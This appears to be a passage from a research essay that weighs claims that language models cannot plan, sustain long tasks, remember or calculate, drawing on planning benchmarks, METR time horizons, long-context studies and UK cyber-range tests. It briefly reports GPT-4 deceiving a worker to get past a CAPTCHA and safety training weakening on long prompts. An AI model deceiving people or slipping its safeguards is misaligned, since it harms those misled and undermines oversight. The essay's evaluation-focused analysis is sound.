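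| System | Solved out of 360, ordinary names | Solved out of 360, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner. That lead is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner in general, especially with one attempt per problem. Gemini did better on four kinds of problem and worse on the other four, so a different mix could have reversed the order. It did best on problems with repetitive solutions. For instance, it solved all 45 in which an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, and 44 of 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies.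 It was weakest at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31, and at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where it solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

The scrambled names made much less difference than in 2023. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245.

Recognising the disguised problems does not seem to explain most of the model's success on them. Its written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, including the blocks problems and Sokoban, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training. However, its total fell by seven on those four kinds and by seven on the other four. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, the total should have fallen much more on the kinds it did not recognise.

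Classical planners still have advantages despite these results. Corrêa and colleagues note that a classical planner often finishes in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model also can't guarantee that it will find a plan when one exists, or that its plan will be valid or the shortest possible. Classical planners remain well ahead at finding shortest plans. These are good reasons for a company that schedules lorries to prefer a classical planner. They matter less to the safety claim, because someone planning an attack does not need the shortest plan and may be willing to pay for one that takes longer to find.

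### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months before that study, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that even reasoning models break down on planning puzzles. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

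In the Apple paper's tests, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The paper makes no claim about existential risk, and it acknowledges that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. But the press covered it widely, and some critics took it as proof that reasoning models do not really reason.

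The quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes two main objections. The first concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat with three seats, but the Apple team included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

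The second objection was that a complete list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi may not fit within a model's output limit, and that models sometimes stop early to avoid a very long answer. In a small, preliminary test, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and several models usually got it right.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 discs, but most models failed before they reached nine. The Apple team also pointed out that with eight discs the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255. An illegal move at that point is a mistake regardless of how the model would have handled the length later.

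An independent test partly supports both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight discs. On River Crossing, however, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, although the Apple team had reported that the older models it tested mostly failed at three pairs with a boat of that size.

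The dispute was partly about what the puzzles measure. Once a player knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi, solving it means carrying out hundreds of simple steps without a mistake. The Apple team did not allow tools because they wanted to test that kind of reasoning, and they compared this to a mathematics exam without software. This is a fair choice for their question, but in a safety test it would be under-elicitation, because a model that can write and run a correct program does not need to list the moves itself.

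The point of collapse has also moved. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem without using tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) continues the study of where models break down, extending the method to nine puzzles and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro.

### A different kind of system

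When o1 did so well, Kambhampati's group argued that it was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". In their view, earlier language models retrieve something close to what they have seen before, while o1 was trained to reason, at least approximately. On this account, o1's success does not count against the claim that language models cannot plan, because o1 is more than a language model.

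This is a reasonable defence of the original research, and later results support it. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without training it to reason at length, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems and none with scrambled names. The old finding still largely held for models of that type.

Research on how models work internally suggests that they do more than retrieve. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model without reasoning training, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, the researchers could detect internal activity representing possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. So a model that produces one token at a time can still choose how a line will end and write towards that ending. But looking one line ahead is a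 very modest form of planning, and it would not solve a blocks problem.

Renaming reasoning models does not make them less able to plan, so the reply does not support the safety claim. Anyone who distinguishes reasoning models from language models should say that older language models were no threat because they could not plan, and that reasoning models need a new assessment.

Some recent work still relies on the older evidence. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that stop at systems like o1 to support its statement that models cannot reliably plan. Its own experiments used small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, but they revealed a weakness that may be worth looking for in larger ones.

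Huang and colleagues gave the models 1,040 questions of eight types and looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would explain which answers were right and wrong. Two abilities fitted best: judging what a single action requires and changes, and judging which situations can ever be reached and which facts must become true at some point in any successful plan. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so being strong in one does not make up for being weak in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. This fits o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals two years earlier. Whether frontier models share the weakness is unknown, because the study did not test any.

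### Puzzles and goals in the world

A planning puzzle leaves out much of what makes real-world goals difficult. The solver knows every relevant fact, has a complete list of actions, and can rely on each action to work. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues divided real-world planning into two stages: finding out which actions are possible and what they do, then choosing and ordering them so that they reach the goal without interfering with each other. They thought language models had an advantage at the first stage because of their broad knowledge, but were very bad at the second. Classical planners are good only at the second stage, since people have to supply the actions. Newer results show that the best language models have largely caught up with classical planners at that stage.

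A system that pursues a goal over a long period also has to work with missing information, notice when something has gone wrong and perhaps deal with people who are trying to stop it. PlanBench includes a very simple case of something going wrong, in which a block unexpectedly moves partway through a plan. GPT-4 found a valid new plan in 48.1% of cases. The later puzzle studies described here mostly test planning from a fixed start, so they provide little evidence of how well models recover.

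Puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous or safe. Fast Downward solved all 600 blocks problems, and nobody considers it dangerous. GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of them, yet it lied to a worker to get past a CAPTCHA.

LeCun could fairly answer that he never meant puzzle-solving when he spoke of planning. The Decoder describes his idea of planning as predicting the results of actions with an abstract model of the world, much as people plan without working out every muscle movement. His evidence that AI still lacks this ability is that no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, and the puzzle results don't refute that. But the more his first premise depends on understanding the physical world, the harder it is to defend his second, that AI would need this kind of planning to threaten humanity. A system that broke into computer networks or deceived people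 through text messages could do a great deal of harm even if it couldn't do these physical tasks.

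## Long tasks, long inputs and accumulating errors

LeCun also argues that language models become less reliable as their answers get longer. A model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. If every token carries a small risk of error, a long enough answer is almost certain to contain a mistake. Researchers also found that models overlooked much of what was in long documents, and LeCun has often said that they lack lasting memory. If all this were still true, a harmful project that took a model many hours would probably fail without anyone intervening.

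### The error formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Even a small *e* makes a long answer unlikely to be entirely correct. If *e* is 0.001, or one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct throughout, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 0.005% chance. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

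On this view, better models only delay the failure. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates the length at which the chance of success falls to one half. It is about 70 tokens when the per-token error rate *e* is 1% and about 700 when *e* is 0.1%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows answers only ten times as long for the same chance of success.

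An early reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, quotes a defender of the argument on why one error might lead to more. A model learns from text that people wrote, but the longer it writes, the more it relies on its own text. In a chess commentary, for example, ChatGPT might write that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue from it. It treats the false statement as true and makes further errors.

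LeCun used the formula to warn that nobody can make these models factual, non-toxic or controllable. But the formula also supports a reassuring claim, since a model that cannot write 10,000 correct tokens presumably cannot carry out a long cyberattack. Both conclusions depend on how well the formula describes real models.

### Where the formula fails

Miranda, who co-wrote the 2023 Stanford paper on scoring rules, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the risk of error is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

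Whether token errors are independent greatly affects the chance that a long answer is correct. Suppose a model gets one answer in a thousand completely wrong and all the others completely right. Its average error rate is still one token in a thousand, but an answer of any length has a 99.9% chance of being correct. Real errors fall somewhere between this extreme and LeCun's assumption of independence. They tend to cluster at difficult points, such as the choice of a method, and almost never occur in the second half of a common word.

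Repair makes an even bigger difference. If the model fixes 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 leaves a lasting error. The table shows the chance of a correct answer with and without repair, under LeCun's other assumptions.

| Length in tokens | No repair | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 0.005% |

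With repair, the model gets 100 times as far before it fails, but it still fails eventually because the remaining errors are permanent. Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model can recover from any error. At each step, the model is either on track or off track, and it can move between the two. If it had a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and a 10% chance of recovering, it would be on track about 99% of the time, however long the task. Miranda proposes testing which description better fits models that work with a reliable checker, such as Lean, but gives no results yet.

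One commenter on the early reply thought the matter was already settled. When a model reasons in writing, it can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of a wrong answer can therefore go down as the text gets longer, which the formula does not allow.

LeCun's defender made a more careful version of the argument. If a model's choice of words differs at all from that of human writers, the probability that people would have produced a given text shrinks exponentially as the text grows, so the model has to cope with text less and less like anything in its training. The reply accepted the calculation but not the conclusion, because a text can be unlike any human text and still make sense. This seems right. The calculation shows that the model will face unfamiliar text, but experiments are needed to find out whether it copes.

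LeCun's formula also depends on what counts as an error. His slides allow for many correct answers, but if these include texts that make a mistake and then correct it, most wrong tokens do not take the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then *e* is the probability of an unrecoverable error. This makes the formula much easier to defend, but nobody can work out this *e* by counting a model's small mistakes. The formula would apply equally to a person writing a book, who makes many errors and fixes most of them.

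LeCun's defender thought that fixing accumulating errors would require a collection of models' mistakes and corrections larger than the internet, which would probably never exist. Reinforcement learning provided another way. It makes a model continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and rewards it when it still reaches the right answer. The defender became less convinced that language models were doomed after trying the chess example on GPT-4, which played legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 before losing track of the board.

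In September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land, LeCun presented the formula again at New York University, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors". He still called the problem unfixable without a major redesign. Reinforcement learning is hard to count as such a redesign, because reasoning models still write one token at a time, which is the feature he blamed.

The argument still holds for errors that a model cannot notice or undo. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot get it back by writing more text, and one that sets off an alarm while breaking into a network may not get another chance. When actions cannot be undone, even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task.

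### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of performance on long tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

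Time horizons are often misread, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular employee might be quicker.

The horizons have grown enormously. METR changed its set of tasks twice in 2026, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

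| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

If a longer task simply means more tokens, then by LeCun's formula the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 means that the rate of fatal errors fell to about a fourteenth of its earlier level in one year. So even someone who accepts the formula cannot treat any particular task length as out of reach.

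The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. This has the same shape as LeCun's formula, but closer study of the data suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 attempted a group of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips had caused the failures, nearly all of the tasks should have had mixed results. The pattern suggests that some tasks needed something GPT-5 could not do, while others of similar length did not.

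Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model that succeeded at 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed at only about 46% of 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

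The latest figures are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. Of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

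METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are also estimates.

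The trend is more reliable than any single estimate of a time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

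Even forecasters who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly an automatic test of success, which much real work lacks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its employees' own tasks and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

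Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than using horizons measured by METR. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, other tests point the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

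METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design tests for its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

There is good evidence that models are limited at work that requires judgement. A one-week horizon doesn't prove that a model can replace an employee for a week. The limit is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. An attacker may also accept one success in two attempts, which an employer usually wouldn't.

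### Long inputs

A model working on a long task has to read a lot of text, including its own earlier steps. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* that models were surprisingly bad at this. They gave models questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Just one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied only its position.

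Given 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% correctly from memory, so it did slightly better without any passages than with the answer in the middle of a long input.

Many models had this weakness, but not all. In a second test, the models had to find the value paired with a given code in a long list of random codes. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly with 300 pairs, while several other models struggled when the pair was in the middle of the list. The paper's broader conclusion, that the language models of the time did not use long inputs reliably, was fair for 2023. Anyone who later cited it as a claim about models in general was relying on a superseded result.

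Newer tests use far longer inputs. In one, a conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this test with inputs of up to a million tokens, about 250 times as long as Liu's 20 passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months earlier, had scored 18.5%.

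A score of 76% still means many mistakes, and a passage is easier to find when the question uses the same words as the passage. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed these shared words in a test called NoLiMa, so models had to connect the question to the passage by meaning. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is a reason to run the same test on current models, but it isn't evidence that they fail it.

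A model does not always need to read a long input all at once. METR does not count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many copies of a model can each search a part. For the same reason, a poor score on long inputs is only limited evidence of safety, because an attacker who wants a model to look for weaknesses in a large program can divide the program into pieces.

Longer context windows also brought a new risk, because safety training that developers had checked on short prompts proved weaker on very long ones.

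### Memory outside the model

LeCun's slides list "no memory" among the defects of language models, and he wants future systems to have a large, persistent store. He is right about the model itself, since nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless it appears in the new prompt. It is tempting to go on to a safety claim:

1. A language model has no lasting memory.
2. Pursuing an aim for days or weeks requires lasting memory.
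3. So a language model cannot pursue an aim for days or weeks.

As with planning, the first premise has to hold for the model together with its scaffold. A scaffold can give an agent a folder where it keeps a list of what it has done, what it has learned and what remains. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold has the model write a summary and starts a new window with that summary at the top. The agent then continues, and can look in its files for details the summary left out. It can also give part of the work to another copy of the model, which reports back only the result.

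These methods let an agent handle far more text than fits in its context window. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by early users who had used more than 20 billion tokens with the model, reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens of a single agent's work, thousands of times more than fits in Opus 4.6's context window. This is a report from enthusiastic users, not a controlled test, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become incoherent as soon as their context window is full.

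An agent can pursue an aim with a much cruder memory than a human's, as long as it can find out what the aim is and what to do next. A folder of notes can be enough for that, though LeCun could reply that it is a poor substitute for the memory he has in mind. Notes don't teach the model new skills, as practice teaches a person, and each summary loses some information, perhaps even an instruction meant to keep the agent from doing harm. The lack of built-in memory doesn't settle whether a model would adopt a harmful aim by itself.

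### Tests that stop too early

An agent that can correct its mistakes and keep notes can use more time productively. This affects safety tests, because testers have to decide how many tokens a model may use. If they set the limit too low, they may record a failure when the model was still making progress.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run into this problem with its cyber ranges. These are simulated networks of several machines with weaknesses, where an attacker must complete a series of steps in order. The institute places an agent on the network with a goal and counts the steps it completes. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

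The institute ran GPT-4o with a limit of 10 million tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the model's performance levelled off long before that limit. A tester who looked only at GPT-4o could reasonably have concluded that larger token budgets were a waste of money.

That conclusion did not hold for later models, which the institute ran for up to 100 million tokens. In its 2026 paper on the ranges, it reported that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The newer models were also much better at the lower limit. On the company network, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o. A 10-million-token test would therefore have shown that models were improving but understated what the new ones could do.

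The change makes sense if newer models are better at recovering from mistakes. Extra tokens do little for a model unless it can learn from a failed approach and try a different one. The ranges do not show directly that this was the cause, since newer models may also have known more about hacking.

A test's budget can therefore go out of date, just as its results can. A limit that was high enough for GPT-4o was too low to show what its successors could do. When METR measures time horizons, it checks whether each model had enough tokens. Safety tests need a similar check. Testers can raise the limit until the score stops improving, or until the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would pay. If they have to stop sooner, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so it can't be used to argue that the model lacks a capability.

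## Arithmetic, with and without written working

Early language models often got simple sums wrong, which looked like good evidence that they only imitated the text they had read. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used one such sum to support a claim about every model trained on text alone. Newer models have disproved the claim about sums. Models can still work out only a limited amount before they start writing, but that limit has been rising.

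### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller's main argument is philosophical. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those marks to something outside language. A language model learns only from form, so in their view its training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages people send along it. One islander then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the octopus is supposed to be unable to understand the instructions because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

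In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five of its continuations. They argued that such questions require a reader to connect language to an external world, here "the world of arithmetic". They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

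The philosophical argument does not support that conclusion. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it implies nothing about performance on tasks that take place entirely in language. Under those definitions, even a translation program with a detailed internal model of the world works without meaning if it built that model from text. "Three plus five equals" is such a task, since the answer is just another word. A pocket calculator can do the sum, and nobody thinks it knows what three apples are. Whether a model gets the sum right is therefore not evidence for or against the philosophical argument. The remark about "any pure LM" is a separate prediction, which tests can check.

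Researchers still disagree about whether the octopus in the thought experiment could understand language. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that the answer depends on what "understanding" means, because text is enough for learning how concepts relate to each other, but acting in the world also takes motor skills. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that statistical patterns in text carry some implicit information about the world. Testing whether a language model can add does not require settling this dispute.

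The prediction was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. That May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had introduced GPT-3 and reported that the model, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right when the prompt contained a few worked examples. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four much smaller base models with no special training in arithmetic scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction.

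Even GPT-2 could learn to add and subtract. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of GPT-2 trained further on arithmetic problems in which every number was split into its digits. Calculon did well at adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers, which GPT-3 did badly, although multiplication remained hard. This suggests that GPT-2 had failed because of how OpenAI trained it, not because models cannot learn arithmetic from text.

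Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller could reply that all these models produce the right digits without knowing what the digits mean. That may be true, but it supports only their philosophical argument, not their prediction, which was about whether a model could do the sum.

### Why sums were hard

The GPT-3 paper is a good record of what early models could do. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored as follows.

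| Problem | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

The prompt mattered a great deal. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4% with no worked examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with several.

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of its wrong answers also looked like failed calculations, such as sums where it had not carried a 1. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy at arithmetic rose with how often the numbers appeared in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, which people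 often write, but failed with less familiar numbers of that size.

Part of the difficulty came from the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. It cuts a long number into pieces, so the model receives those pieces rather than a row of digits. Early tokenisers did this unpredictably. One might split 54321 into 543 and 21, but 54322 into 54 and 322. A person adding numbers in this form would first have to work out which digits were tens and which were hundreds.

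Carrying is also awkward, because a model normally writes its answer from left to right. People add from right to left, so they know what to carry before they reach the next column. For example, 4,728 + 5,271 is 9,999, but 4,728 + 5,272 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so a model has to take account of the last column before it can write the first digit.

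A model also has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. It passes the text through the same number of layers before producing the next token, however hard the sum is. The small model Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. If the calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers can carry out, the model has to use a shortcut or guess, unless it can write down a partial result and continue from there.

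None of these difficulties explains why GPT-2 failed to add three and five. The sum involves no carrying and, when written in words, has no long numbers to split. GPT-2 had probably not learned basic addition well enough.

### "Faith and Fate"

By 2023, multiplication had replaced addition as the standard example of failure. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer. The paper found the same pattern in logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and in a problem about picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two that are side by side.

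The researchers wanted to know whether models learn a general method or only match parts of a problem to similar ones from training, so they trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly every problem up to a certain size. It then solved new problems of those sizes almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. A child who has really learned long multiplication can use the same method on longer numbers, although it takes more time and the child may make mistakes.

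Training GPT-3 on examples that included every step of written working did not solve this. The model was again nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen in training and failed completely on larger ones. The researchers also continued training long after the scores had stopped improving, because some small models suddenly learn a general rule at that stage. They spent $50,000 on this without written steps and $40,000 with them, and neither run helped with larger numbers.

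Dziri and colleagues concluded that models rely largely on pattern matching. They also made a mathematical argument, similar to LeCun's, that errors multiply as a calculation gets longer. They suggested that language models of this type "could be inherently limited" at problems with many dependent steps, and that asking for step-by-step solutions would not remove the difficulty.

The experiments were thorough, and GPT-4 was the best model available when the paper came out. The broader suggestion has held up less well. In the planning tests described earlier, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps without any tools, a far longer chain than any multiplication in "Faith and Fate". However, "Faith and Fate" said only that models were limited "out-of-the-box" and that "fundamental innovations" would be needed. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning could count as one.

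Earlier evidence also suggested that the way a model learns the steps matters. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested several methods on additions of up to 30 digits. DeBERTa, trained on sums with up to five digits, was almost perfect at those and scored zero on longer ones, even with detailed written steps. Models that learned from a "tutor", a program that demonstrated every action, got 100% at every length. But addition is easier than multiplication, and the tutor method is hard to extend to problems for which nobody has written a demonstration.

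### One multiplication, three ways

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) gives the example 592 × 392, which equals 232,064.

A model that has to answer a multiplication problem at once can find some of the digits by shortcut. If the factors round to 600 and 400, the product is roughly 240,000, so it probably begins with 2. Two small models, Llama 2-7B and 13B, predicted that digit correctly and confidently. The last digit should be just as easy, because it depends only on the factors' last digits, here 2 × 2. The middle digits are much harder because they depend on several smaller products and the carries between columns. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn shortcuts for the outer digits, so an answer can look nearly right even when the model has not done the whole calculation.

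With written working, the model can divide the problem into easier ones:

1. 592 × 2 = 1,184
2. 592 × 90 = 53,280
3. 592 × 300 = 177,600
4. 1,184 + 53,280 = 54,464
5. 54,464 + 177,600 = 232,064

Once the model has written a line, it can read the result instead of working it out again, and each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. It can still make mistakes. For example, failing to carry a 1 from the tens column when adding the three products gives 231,964. But the mistake is written down, so the model may detect and correct it.

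With a calculator, the model only has to recognise that the problem needs multiplication and copy the two numbers into a program. The program returns 232,064, and longer numbers are almost no harder. GPT-3 could already call simple programs in the 2022 addition tests.

Arithmetic without written working, with written working, and with a calculator are three different abilities, and anyone reporting a test should state which one it measures. A low score without written working shows only how much the model can calculate internally, not what it can do for almost all users, who let it write or use a calculator.

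### Mathematics in late 2026

*Language Model Behavior* reported in 2023 that models solved fewer than 10% of competition mathematics problems, even with additional training. In July 2026, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

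The most famous result was that November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community certified the 17-million-line proof the day after its release. Further computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the result, a proof of a more general version, and a rewritten proof of only 76,000 lines. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

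In 2020, Bender and Koller thought that no pure language model could add three and five. Six years later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released, in the same month, an AI-written proof about the limits of arithmetic, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that the proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

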